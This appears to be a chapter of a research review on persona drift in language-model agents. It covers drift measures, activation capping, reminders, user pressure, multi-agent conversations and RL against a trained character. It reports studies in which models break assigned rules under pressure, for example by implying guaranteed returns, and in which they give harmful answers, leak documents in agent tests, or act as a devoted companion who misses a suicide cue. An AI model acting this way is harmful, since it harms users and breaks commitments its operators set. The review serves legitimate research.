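A refund agent may handle hundreds of messages in one session. Its memory of the dishonest customer stays near the top of the context window and may lose influence as receipts, complaints and the agent's own replies accumulate below it. Researchers call any gradual departure from an assigned or default persona "persona drift", and it can happen even when no user is trying to break the persona.

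In the first section's terms, drift is a change in D(c) as the conversation grows. In the refund table, for example, the disposition shifts slightly, from −20 to −17 points, after 200 messages. Measuring drift this way requires a decision that can be counted and a baseline agent with an equally long history. Few studies of drift count decisions, and most use one of three other measures.

### Questionnaires, outside ratings and distances

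The simplest method is to give the agent the same questionnaire at several points in the conversation. But if the persona's description is still in the context window, the answers may stay the same only because the model can still read the description, even if it has stopped acting on it.

Outside ratings avoid this problem. People or other models read the agent's messages and score how strongly they express the persona. But these scores also depend on the topic, so a wary agent will look less wary while it answers questions about opening hours.

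A third method compares the agent's answers to one fixed question, or probe. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, asked simulated clients about their concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again at intervals, and calculated

drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

A₀ is the first answer, Aₜ is the answer after *t* turns, and E converts each answer into an embedding. Identical answers have a cosine of 1, so their drift is 0. This measure needs no judge, but it counts harmless rewording as drift and can miss a reversal. "I would refuse this refund" and "I would approve this refund" share a topic and differ by only one word, so their embeddings may be close together. The measure also still relies on self-reports.

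Asking an agent about its persona in the middle of a conversation may remind it of the persona. Researchers can avoid this by asking the question in a copy of the conversation and then discarding the copy.

### Instructions that fade within eight rounds

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, an early and much-cited demonstration of drift, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. They wrote 100 prompts, such as "Always reply in French", each with a probe question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. In 200 conversations of eight rounds each, LLaMA-2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's, which it had never seen, presumably by imitating the partner's messages.

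Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention. When a model generates the next token, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over all the earlier tokens. The share that goes to the system prompt is

π(t) = α(t, 1) + α(t, 2) + … + α(t, n)

where α(t, i) is the weight on token *i* and the prompt is *n* tokens long. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 200-token prompt would get 50% of it after 400 tokens and 5% after 4,000. In a head that they examined in the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, the share stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. So the length of the text can't be the whole explanation, and the arrival of someone else's words seems to matter.

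They offer attention decay as a hypothesis, since they observed only that it occurs alongside drift. A method that boosts attention to the system prompt balanced stability and general performance better than repeating the prompt did, which gives the hypothesis some support. The models are now old, and many of the instructions concerned format or tone, so the experiment provides little evidence about how quickly a current model would lose an invented past.

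### Steady self-reports, fading behaviour

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, used questionnaires and outside ratings in the same conversations. They gave seven models descriptions of a person with high, moderate or low ADHD symptoms, but no life story. Each model then talked for 18 turns about a typical workday with a neutral partner that asked only simple follow-up questions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a 12-item symptom scale about itself. Three of the seven models also rated every conversation up to that point, including their own, on the observer version of the scale. Scores run from 0 to 36, and the table shows the change from turn 6 to turn 18.

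| Persona | Self-report | Outside rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 → 15.3 | 1.4 → 1.8 |
| Low | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.1 → 0.3 |
| Moderate | 16.8 → 16.8 | 13.2 → 10.8 |
| High | 28.2 → 28.4 | 17.5 → 14.0 |

The self-reports stayed the same, while the outside ratings fell for both personas with noticeable symptoms. The characters in *ANIMASK* likewise had steady identity scores that did not predict their choices. The first row gives another reason to be cautious about questionnaires. Raters saw hardly any symptoms in the models with no persona, but these models reported almost as many as those with the moderate persona.

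Most of the persona's effect lasted, however. Compared with having no persona, the high-symptom description added about 16 points to the outside rating at turn 6 and 12 points at turn 18, a loss of about a quarter. The loss varied between models. With the high-symptom persona, GPT-5.1's rating fell by 5.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 1.6.

The raters reread the whole conversation each time, which may hide some of the decline. If they averaged over everything they read, the last six turns alone would score about 11.4. But raters may judge long texts differently from short ones. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues add that the topic may have changed, or that the bland partner may have given the personas little to react to. They checked the model raters against five psychologists and found very good agreement, but they used single written accounts of a workday, not long conversations.

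*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, had raters score only the latest four turns. Four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Over 28 turns, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a scale of 0 to 54, much more steeply than in the earlier study. From turn 8 onwards it fell by about 2.4 points every four turns, or 12 points in all, so the other 8 points must have been lost between turns 4 and 8.

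Ratings could also fall quickly at the start because a speaker stops mentioning a trait they still have. A real student might say early on that they can't concentrate in lessons, then talk about other things even though they still can't concentrate. Neither study includes a human conversation for comparison, so we don't know how far a real person's ratings would have fallen.

### Values that never took hold

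Drift matters only if the agent first adopts the persona. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built 1,238 agents from respondents to the World Values Survey. Each agent's prompt described its demographic background, communication style and position on two scales. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values. Each agent had about six conversations on topics such as retirement age and automation, and the software stored a summary of each conversation for use in the next.

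A model judge then worked out each agent's values from what it had said. The table shows how many agents expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations, under the stricter of two criteria, and how many had changed position by the end.

| Model | Expressed assigned values at the start | Changed later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

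On these figures, failing to adopt the values is a far bigger problem than losing them. But the low rates of change are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because they include the majority of agents, which never adopted their values. An agent that has already reverted to the model's usual opinions has few assigned values left to lose. The final judgement also covered the whole history, including the first two conversations, so only a large late change would have affected it.

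Agents with moderate values were especially bad at keeping them. At the start, 19.8% of the agents were assigned balanced values on both scales, but by the final evaluation only 13.0% were balanced with GPT-4o and 6.6% with Gemma. The share of agents with both traditional and survival values grew from 10.3% to between 18.4% and 39.2%, depending on the model. A developer who reads a few sensible conversations would not notice that the population has shifted.

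Agents were less likely to express their assigned values when their profiles also included demographic facts. In a test with 82 agents, Atif and colleagues removed age, occupation, religion and other demographic facts but kept the values. With those facts removed, 71% of agents expressed their values at the start with GPT-4o, and 68% did with Gemini. Demographic facts aren't a life story, but a life story usually contains them, and they may lead the model to assume opinions that contradict the assigned ones. A persuasive communication style also multiplied the odds of failure by 3 to 5, perhaps because the agents chose the arguments most likely to win.

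### Thousands of steps of coding

Conversations of 18 or 28 turns are short by the standards of working agents. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, took a real programming session of 1,242 user turns, in which the agent had carried out 9,643 steps, and saved the context at 12 points. They asked 23 models from ten organisations 25 probe questions at each point, such as which programming language they liked best. A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the manner of a standard assistant. As a control, the models answered the same questions after an equally long stretch of meaningless filler text. The drift gap is

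Δ = (average score after filler) − (average score after the real session)

The main results come from five probes about the model as a programmer. On these, 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. After the filler, a typical model would say it has no preferences, while after the real session it might pick Python and praise the quick feedback.

Claude had produced the whole session, and every other model read it as if it were its own history. This let the researchers compare models on identical text, but they were measuring how far a model picks up another assistant's manner from its context. They did not test whether the 23 models would drift as much in sessions of their own. Li and colleagues' chatbots took on their partner's instructions, so another assistant's text could well cause more drift than a model's own.

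Ding and colleagues then tested 57 sessions from two coding tools, mainly with Claude Sonnet 5. The average gap was only 0.165, and judges from five model families disagreed even about its direction. The models answered direct questions about identity much the same way after real work as after filler, but their tone changed, and so did how readily they stated preferences. These changes were already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly, and condensing the history made little difference. Unrelated or shuffled sessions had a similar effect. This suggests that practical work changes a model's manner almost at once, whereas the word "drift" implies a gradual change. Newer models vary widely, with a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

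Naming a favourite language is a matter of style unless it affects which language the agent uses. One test looked at conduct by asking for a single command with no introduction or formatting. After the real session, the four Anthropic models in this test broke the format more often, and several models from other companies wrote much longer answers. When the models continued the programming task, the real history helped them fill in tool calls correctly because it contained the right file names and error messages. None of the models had an invented persona, so the experiment shows only how stable the default persona is.

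### A direction inside the network

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift from the network's internal activity, without a questionnaire or a judge. They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found the axis as follows:

1. They listed 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and hermit, and wrote five system prompts for each.
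2. The model answered 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model discarded the answers that weren't in character.
3. For each role, they averaged the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a layer of the network computes for every token.
4. They did the same for answers the model gave as its ordinary self.
5. They subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant.

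The result is a direction, *v*, that points from role-playing in general towards the default assistant. Projecting a new answer's activation *h* onto *v*, written ⟨h, v⟩, gives the answer's position on this axis. A high value means the model is in its usual assistant state.

Two checks suggest that the axis is more than an artefact of the subtraction. First, a standard method for finding the main way the roles differ from one another gave a very similar direction, even though it did not use the assistant. Second, when Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models took on roles more completely. For example, Qwen normally named the company that had developed it when it was playing an economist and was asked where it came from. After the push, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo.

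They then used the axis to track models during conversations. Other models played users in 100 conversations in each of four areas. Each conversation had up to 15 turns, and the model under test had no system prompt. All three models stayed close to their assistant state when discussing coding and writing, but moved a long way towards the other end of the axis in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

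The user's messages explain much of the difference, as their content accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Practical requests, such as asking for a checklist or an edit, kept the model in its assistant state. It moved away when users disclosed emotional pain, asked it to write in a particular voice, or pressed it to describe its own inner experience. Therapy and philosophy conversations consist largely of such messages. How far the model moved from its previous reply was much harder to predict, which suggests its position depends more on the latest message than on where it was before. The number of turns is therefore a poor guide to drift, although each message depends on the conversation so far.

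Therapy as a topic doesn't seem to be the problem in itself. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models towards the assistant end, the models became more likely to describe their job as therapist or consultant. In one of their case studies, Qwen stopped acting like a professional helper and acted like a devoted companion instead. It promised to stay with an isolated user forever and missed a possible reference to suicide.

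To prevent this, they limited how far the activations could move, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here τ is a minimum position along *v*, set at about the assistant's typical value. Suppose *v* has length 1 and τ is 10. An activation at 12 is unchanged, while one at 7 is moved up to 10 by adding three units of *v*. With capping in a block of middle-to-late layers, Qwen and Llama gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to elicit them. Their scores on ability tests stayed about the same. In replays of the case studies, the capped model still offered comfort but encouraged the user to seek other people.

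### An invented persona far from the default

Movement along this axis is a problem for a developer who wants the default persona, but for one who has written an invented past, the problem is the model's return to the default. Lu and colleagues give one example of such a return. They told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, which put it far from its assistant state. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, and requests for practical explanations brought it back. After enough of these requests, Qwen was in its normal range again and refused to help with a false passport about half the time, although it had answered all the earlier unethical questions.

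If other personas behave like this one, an invented past will influence an agent most when someone asks about it and least during ordinary work. That would be unfortunate for the refund agent, because nearly all the messages it receives are practical requests. It could tell a curious customer a moving story about its old shop and then decide the claim exactly as the default assistant would.

*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) reports a similar return to the default with personas that do have a backstory. As the conversation gets longer, the model's general habits increasingly override details of the backstory. The paper's system compresses a backstory of about 200 tokens into a list of 384 numbers, so some details may be lost before the conversation starts.

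Distance along the axis does not measure how much of the persona is lost. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant but behave very differently, and an agent could be thoroughly assistant-like and still refuse more refunds. Since reviewers and evaluators are near the assistant end, a past as a careful auditor may be easier to sustain than one as an embittered hermit, but nobody has tested whether this holds for decisions. The three models are also well behind current ones, and the users were simulated.

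Activation capping wouldn't help an agent keep a persona far from the default assistant, because it would hold the agent closer to that default. A developer could try the same method with a direction for the invented persona, but would first have to show that moving activations along this direction changes the agent's decisions.

### Which reminders help

Most developers can't change a model's activations, but they can add reminders of its persona. Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 of their conversations with the simulated student. One was a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona in the system prompt. Another repeated the full persona description. For the last, a separate monitor model compared the latest ratings of 18 behaviours with those from the first four turns, then wrote a short instruction about any behaviour that had faded. The software added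 each reminder for one reply only, either on a fixed schedule or whenever the rating had moved by more than about 4 points.

| Reminder | First rating | Last rating | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
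| Specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column compares the rates of decline after turn 8, when the reminders could start to work. All of the reminders slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Reminders triggered by signs of drift did no better overall than scheduled ones, perhaps because the persona had already faded by the time they were given. For the moderate persona, the two-sentence reminder made no statistically significant difference.

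The benefit also wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the rating barely changed between consecutive measurements when a reminder came between them, but fell about 5 points when none did. The intervals without a reminder include the steep early drop, which exaggerates the contrast.

The success of the specific instructions is hard to interpret because the monitor had the same list of 18 behaviours that the raters scored, so it could direct the student to show exactly what would raise the rating. Finding out whether the persona as a whole had recovered would require testing behaviour outside the list.

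For the default persona, Ding and colleagues inserted one exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and gave an example of the required format. This restored the standard manner in nearly all the models. But on other formats, an exchange with the same structure and no mention of a persona worked just as well, so part of the benefit may come from any clear interruption.

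### Whether a persona that needs reminding is a disposition

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else. Because of a software fault, the system prompt included the persona only on the first turn of each session, although the conversation history still showed the agent acting as Paul.

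Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault. After one to fifteen automated status checks, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, for example by denying that it was Paul. It never failed in the 20 sessions that kept the persona in the system prompt on every turn. When the prompt was restored, the agent acted as Paul again in all 10 sessions tested. The number of status checks did not affect how often the agent failed, so this change was also sudden rather than gradual.

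The conversation could maintain the persona for a while. In 20 sessions where a lively exchange with a person came before the turn without the prompt, the agent never lost its identity. But normal conversation was not a reliable sign of recovery. Some of the agents that had failed went back to chatting naturally after the user corrected them, yet when asked who was speaking, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 in the control group. Fraile Navarro concludes that a persona can be represented in the context without the model speaking as that persona. The test covers only self-description, so it doesn't show whether the agent's decisions changed along with its name.

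By the definition in the first section, a disposition has to hold when the length of the interaction changes. An agent that is wary only in its first reply after a reminder therefore doesn't have a wary disposition. But when a developer sends the persona with every request, the model, the stored past and the software that supplies it form a larger system. That system can have a disposition even if the model alone would lose it. An agent with retrieved memories similarly depends on its search step.

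The reminder "Remember your persona" doesn't mention refunds, so if it makes the agent stricter again, the strictness must come from the invented past. An instruction to check every receipt might have the same effect on an agent with no invented past. A fair test would therefore give identical reminders to agents with and without the memory and measure D(c) at several points between reminders. If the gap appears only when the reminder specifies the action, the developer could keep the instruction and not write an autobiography.

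### When the other speaker is also a model

A refund agent may spend much of its time talking to customers' or suppliers' agents, and two models can shift each other away from their intended behaviour. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics from opposing sides for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its messages moved towards an end region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. The same thing happened when both copies had a neutral role, so the pattern comes from the model more than from the assigned side. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors. In the best-known example, which Anthropic described in 2025, two copies of Claude Opus 4 would drift from philosophy into mutual gratitude and then into near-wordless symbols.

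To measure influence between different models, Ko and Geiping compared where model A ended up with partner B to where each of them ended up alone:

pull(A) = (m − a) · (b − a) / ‖b − a‖²

Here *a* and *b* are the embeddings of A's and B's last messages when each debated itself, and *m* is the embedding of A's last message when it debated B. A pull of 0 means A made no progress towards B's usual end point, and 1 means it went the whole way. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, at 0.27, and its partners began to comment on the conversation itself, as Haiku tends to do. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, at 0.67, though this seems to depend on a single pairing with GPT-4o mini.

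Embeddings mix style with content, so Ko and Geiping also asked the debaters for their opinion after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutrality, whichever side they had to defend. Some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal ended up more supportive of it, while Grok 4.1 held firmly to its position. The personas consisted of a side and some reasons for it, and the opinions are self-reports. Still, the results suggest that how well a model keeps an assigned view depends partly on which model it is and which model it is talking to.

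Some of this confusion has a simpler cause. As with Paul, the software doesn't make clear to the model which speaker it is. In Luo and Laban's simulations, a client with an invented personality and problem talked to an adviser, and the client sometimes started to talk like the adviser. When the conversation was recorded in the usual way, human annotators found this in 9 to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. Luo and Laban then changed only the labels in the history, so that each agent could tell its own messages from its partner's, and the annotators found no cases. Drift on the embedding measure also fell, though only slightly and not for every kind of probe.

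## What happens when users push against the persona

A persona can fade even when nobody is trying to change it, but users often do try, because it keeps them from getting something they want. When the refund agent turns a customer down, the customer may find the receipt, threaten to complain, or tell the agent to stop pretending to be a shopkeeper, and each of these tests something different.

### Reasons, pressure and requests to drop the role

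The receipt is a good reason to approve the refund, and a wary agent should give way to it, as a wary person would. The threat has no bearing on whether the claim is honest, so an agent with a stable disposition should resist it. A simple score can combine the two:

selectivity = P(changes its decision | good reason) − P(changes its decision | pressure alone)

An agent that gives way to good reasons 90% of the time and to bare pressure 10% of the time scores 0.8. An agent that always gives way, or never does, scores 0.

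Some pushes mix reasons with pressure. A customer who claims to be the shop's manager gives the agent a reason if it can check the claim, but only pressure if it can't. Psychologists make a similar distinction between informational conformity, following others because they may know better, and normative conformity, following them to be accepted. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment in which models conformed more when their peers supposedly had extra information, which is reasonable. But five of the six models also conformed for social reasons, for example when the ballot was named instead of secret.

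Asking an agent that plays a wary shopkeeper to drop the role tests whether its wariness depends on the character. If it agrees that it is software but still asks for proof of purchase before giving a refund, the wariness doesn't depend on the role. If it approves the refund without proof but still talks like a shopkeeper, only the manner has persisted. *Open Character Training* told models to drop the act, but mostly tested whether their manner persisted.

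An invented past has a weakness that a plain rule lacks, because the customer can correctly point out that the agent never ran a shop or lost a month's takings. If the agent's caution about refunds rests only on that loss, the objection is a good reason to abandon the caution. The caution is less vulnerable to this objection if the agent also has a true reason for it, such as that some refund claims are fraudulent.

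### One-sentence personas and a unanimous group

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant answers. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) repeated the experiment with five scripted peers and three open models. When the prompt presented the task as routine, with no persona, the models almost never followed the group. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 83% of trials, stating the right answer and then giving the group's answer instead. It may have been acting out a famous result, since the same pressure had almost no effect when the prompt didn't name the experiment.

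Bose then added a one-sentence persona. When the experiment was named, a persona who was warm and valued group harmony raised conformity to 97% in gpt-oss-120B, and from almost zero to 46% in Llama 3.3 70B. A sceptical persona who was comfortable disagreeing eliminated conformity in all three models. These effects are far larger than the one in *The Personality Illusion*, where agreeable trait words barely changed how often models gave in to a user's opinion. This is probably because Bose's sentences almost state the behaviour the test measures. Bose warns that the models may be following an instruction.

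The effect didn't always carry over to new material. When Bose replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols, the agreeable Llama's conformity fell from 46% to 4%, while gpt-oss-120B's fell only to 86%.

In another test, a peer made a burdensome request of gpt-oss-120B, sometimes after doing it a favour. The model always agreed under the agreeable persona and almost never under the sceptical one, regardless of the favour. The personas determined the choice almost entirely, but they also made the model ignore a circumstance that might reasonably have mattered. This resembles the rigid rule in the earlier payoff example more than a disposition that responds to reasons.

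### PERSIST and the user's own preferences

*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark called PERSIST to test commitments over longer conversations. Its "persona" is the assistant's record of the user's preferences, not a character the assistant plays. PERSIST can therefore show whether something established early survives later pressure, but not whether an agent keeps its own invented character.

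Each conversation has three phases and lasts about 13 turns. In the anchoring phase, the user establishes stable preferences, such as a vegetarian diet, over about three turns. The fluctuation phase adds about four turns of partial or passing cues. In the confrontation phase, the user challenges the preferences for about six turns, using one main form of social influence: authority, conformity, emotional appeals, urgency, favours that invite a return, or appeals to the relationship. The assistant should keep to the preferences, ask for clarification when the evidence is unclear, and adapt if the user has really changed their mind.

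Zhang and colleagues propose a method called CORE, which separates what a message suggests from what the assistant should record. For each preference, it stores a probability for every possible value. It estimates how relevant and ambiguous a new message is and how far it conflicts with the record, then chooses to commit the evidence, defer it or ignore it. The update is

new probability(v) ∝ old probability(v) × exp(g × Δ(v))

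Here Δ(v) is how strongly the message supports value *v*, and *g* is a gate between 0 and 1. The gate is 0 unless CORE commits the evidence.

In a made-up example, the record gives "vegetarian" a probability of 80% and "eats meat" 20%, and a message scores −1 for "vegetarian" and +1 for "eats meat". With the gate fully open, one message lowers "vegetarian" to 35%. With the gate at 0.3, one message lowers it only to 69%, but three make "eats meat" the more likely option. The formula counts each repetition as new evidence, so resistance to nagging depends on the decision to defer or ignore the repeated messages.

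The main comparison used Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. MemoryBank stores past interactions as text, and RLPA trains the model to maintain a changing user profile. The table shows how often the assistant's replies preserved the preference under confrontation and how often they avoided blind compliance.

| Method | Preserved the preference | Avoided blind compliance |
|---|---|---|
| MemoryBank | 68.4% | 62.8% |
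| RLPA | 71.9% | 66.1% |
| CORE | 80.8% | 76.4% |

CORE's advantage was similar for all six forms of influence. But CORE still complied blindly in almost a quarter of the cases where it should have resisted.

CORE wrongly overwrote the record in about 11% of ambiguous or conflicting cases, compared with about 21% for RLPA and 32% for a model with ordinary fine-tuning. This comparison is less reliable than the table, because Zhang and colleagues read CORE's decisions from its internal log but inferred the other systems' decisions from their behaviour. When CORE should have asked a question, it failed to do so 18% of the time, or 43% without its clarification step.

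Resistance to pressure is useful only if the system still updates when a user's preference changes. When a user clearly stated a lasting change, CORE gave the new preference a probability of 0.58 immediately and 0.82 two updates later. A tentative change reached only 0.43 until the user confirmed it, and an exception for one task left the record unchanged. On another benchmark, where reliable evidence changed or confirmed a preference, CORE held the right value 71.7% of the time, compared with 68.8% for RLPA. Most of CORE's improvement was therefore in resisting pressure, with a small gain in following good evidence.

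CORE wrongly recorded a preference in 20.9% of cases when pressure came before the user had established one, compared with 11.6% when it came after. A backstory in the system prompt also comes before any pressure, which might help the agent stick to it. But users know their own diets best, so their insistence is some evidence, whereas a customer's insistence on a refund is almost none. The refund agent should therefore be harder to persuade than the assistant in PERSIST.

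### A change of tone and a broken promise

In *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation*, Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues (2026) had one model question a role-playing healthcare assistant, customer support agent and financial adviser for ten turns each. An automatic judge then scored the conversations. The personas were role descriptions with three or four explicit rules, such as never guaranteeing returns, and none included a life story. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B.

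The baseline used only pressure to abandon the role. The full test mixed this with emotional pressure, challenges to the agent's authority and other strategies. Consistency and rule violations are both scored from 0 to 1, and the table shows the baseline score followed by the full test score.

| Persona | Consistency | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare assistant | 0.83 → 0.61 | 0.09 → 0.29 |
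| Customer support agent | 0.86 → 0.67 | 0.07 → 0.23 |
| Financial adviser | 0.85 → 0.64 | 0.08 → 0.26 |

The fall in consistency looks serious, but the formula explains much of it:

consistency = 1 − contradiction rate − 0.1 × number of tone shifts

Two extra changes of tone in a conversation are enough to cause a drop of 0.2. Shouqi and colleagues report that tone was the main cause, as agents alternated between formal and sympathetic language when the questioner applied emotional pressure. Replying sympathetically to someone in distress doesn't show that the agent has given up a commitment, and it may even be good conduct.

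The financial adviser did give one up when it implied guaranteed returns under pressure from claimed authority. It could have done so in a perfectly steady professional voice, with no loss of consistency from tone. The violation score measures this kind of failure directly:

violation score = 2 × violations / (number of replies × number of rules)

With ten replies and four rules, the adviser's scores correspond to about 1.7 violations at the baseline and 5.3 under mixed pressure. Some of these may be false alarms, because the judge relies partly on keywords. Its warning signs for the healthcare assistant include "you have", which could introduce a diagnosis or a list of options. But false alarms probably don't explain the whole increase, since three experts scored violations slightly higher than the judge did in a sample of 60 turns.

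Failures became more common after the sixth turn. The length of the conversation may not be the cause, since the questioner favoured milder strategies in the first three turns. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did somewhat better as the healthcare assistant, but both also broke its rules under pressure. All three models date from 2024, so these failure rates may not apply to current models.

The baseline also limits what the study can show about personas. It already includes pressure to drop the role, so we can't tell how the agents would have scored without that pressure. The study also didn't test an agent without a persona, so we can't tell how much of the good conduct came from the assistant's default behaviour. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compared characters built on the same system and found that their tone and humour differed sharply while their advice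 stayed substantially the same. If a persona changes only the tone, an agent that drops it under pressure may still make the same decisions.

### A life story against a short card

It is hard to find studies that give one agent a life story and another a short card with the same values, then push both equally hard to abandon those values. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2024) come close in *Human Simulacra*. They gave 11 invented characters detailed life stories and put them through Asch's conformity experiment, using GPT-4-Turbo and a system of cooperating agents that retrieved and analysed memories. Strong-willed characters always gave the right answer and compliant ones always followed the group, whereas real people waver more as the pressure continues.

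The life stories may not have caused this difference, because the profiles also included explicit trait descriptions. Xie and colleagues describe Erica, a compliant character, as often withholding her opinion to avoid upsetting others, and Bose's results suggest that one such sentence could be enough. The task also has the same right answer for everyone, so a character can resist the group without relying on values from its life story.

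Xie and colleagues compared a short biography with longer material, though without group pressure. Human judges scored how well GPT-4-Turbo's responses to 55 imagined situations fitted the character. Responses scored 69.0% with the short biography and 65.5% when passages retrieved from the life story were added. The full system scored 77.5%, but it also added separate steps for emotional and logical analysis, so the improvement can't be attributed to the life story alone.

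*PICon* (Kim, Im et al., 2026) used sustained questioning to look for contradictions in personas' accounts of themselves. Five groups of ten personas ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. Those with life stories from *Human Simulacra* avoided contradicting themselves in 88% of turns, compared with 97 to 98% for the other groups, which mostly used profiles, descriptions or survey answers. But they also gave a real answer in more turns (74%, compared with 38 to 71%), which left more room for mistakes. The questions were about facts such as jobs and family, so the results don't show which personas would keep their values.

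*LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) calls for shared persona datasets that vary commitments and memories in a controlled way. For the refund agent, the decisive comparison would give two agents the same commitment, to ask for written proof when a claim looks suspicious. One would get a short card stating the commitment, and the other a life story in which the narrator learned it. The story should name the same action as the card, since concrete wording can affect behaviour by itself. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) offers a precedent for separating the story from the stated disposition, since it used personality scores only to write each character's formative memories and then discarded the scores.

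A third agent would get an irrelevant life story of the same length, and a fourth would get no persona. All four would handle the same claims under four conditions: no push, a genuine receipt, pressure without a reason, and a request to drop the role. The tester would count approvals and score tone separately. Around 200 runs per agent in each condition would usually be enough to distinguish an agent that gives in 10% of the time from one that gives in 20% of the time.

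If the agent with the life story gave in to pressure less often than the agent with the card, but accepted genuine receipts just as readily, the invented past would have strengthened its commitment. If the agent with the life story also rejected more genuine receipts, the story would have made it more stubborn, and the shop could get the same result from a stricter rule.

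## What happens when later training rewards the opposite

A customer who argues with the refund agent changes only the text in its context window, and the next conversation starts afresh. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the agent's weights, which also hold any character it gained from training. If a shop rewards its agent for every approval during RL, it adjusts the same weights that make the agent wary. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* adds that RL may use as much computing power as pretraining, on very different data, so a persona chosen during instruction tuning can drift unpredictably.

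A common form of RL compares each attempt with the average score of a group of attempts at the same task, so if every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing. A trait can therefore slow the training by making the rewarded behaviour rare. If the agent approves 8% of suspicious claims, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one approval is

1 − (1 − 0.08)¹⁶ = 0.74

If it approves 1%, the chance is only 0.15. But each rewarded approval makes further approvals more likely, so a low starting rate delays the change but doesn't prevent it.

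Suppose the agent ends up approving almost every suspicious refund. Its wariness may be gone, so that it also treats warranty claims like an agent that had the same training but no invented past. The wariness may instead survive outside the rewarded task, with D(c) near zero for refunds but clearly negative for warranties. Or the agent may still call itself wary but find a reason to treat each claim as an exception.

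### Five rules for a small model

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger trained a character into gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and then rewarded the model for breaking the character's rules. The constitution that defined the character had no life story. Its five rules were to never game an evaluation, be honest, prefer six listed cheeses, favour America, and not help anyone cause serious harm. One version of the constitution gave no reason for the rules. In another, the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them. A third derived the other four rules from loyalty to America.

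The character training had three stages. The researchers first trained the model on 25 million tokens of synthetic documents about the rules. They then trained it on about 5,100 example answers, some about the constitution and the rest about mathematics and code. The model had generated these answers with the constitution in its prompt, along with an instruction to consider the relevant rules while reasoning. The researchers removed the constitution and the instruction before training. The final stage was 60 steps of RL, in which a Claude model rewarded helpful answers that broke no rule.

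Afterwards, the models almost always picked the listed cheese and the American company, which the original model rarely did. The original gave harmful answers to 8.1% of harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and the character-trained models to at most 1.4%. But when the models acted as office agents with a chance to do harm, such as leaking documents, two of the three character-trained versions took harmful actions in 9.6% and 6.5% of runs, compared with 2.4% for the original. The character therefore did not reliably guide the models' actions, even before any training rewarded the opposite.

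### Rewarding answers to harmful requests

In the first experiment, each harmful request appeared once in plain words and once as a maths problem. Training rewarded full answers to the maths versions and penalised full answers to the plain ones. On the remaining prompts, it rewarded either general helpfulness or following the constitution. The table shows how often the models gave seriously harmful answers to 313 new requests written as maths problems.

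| Model | Reward on other prompts | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Helpfulness | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained | Helpfulness | 0–1% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Original | Constitution | 8% | 67% | – |
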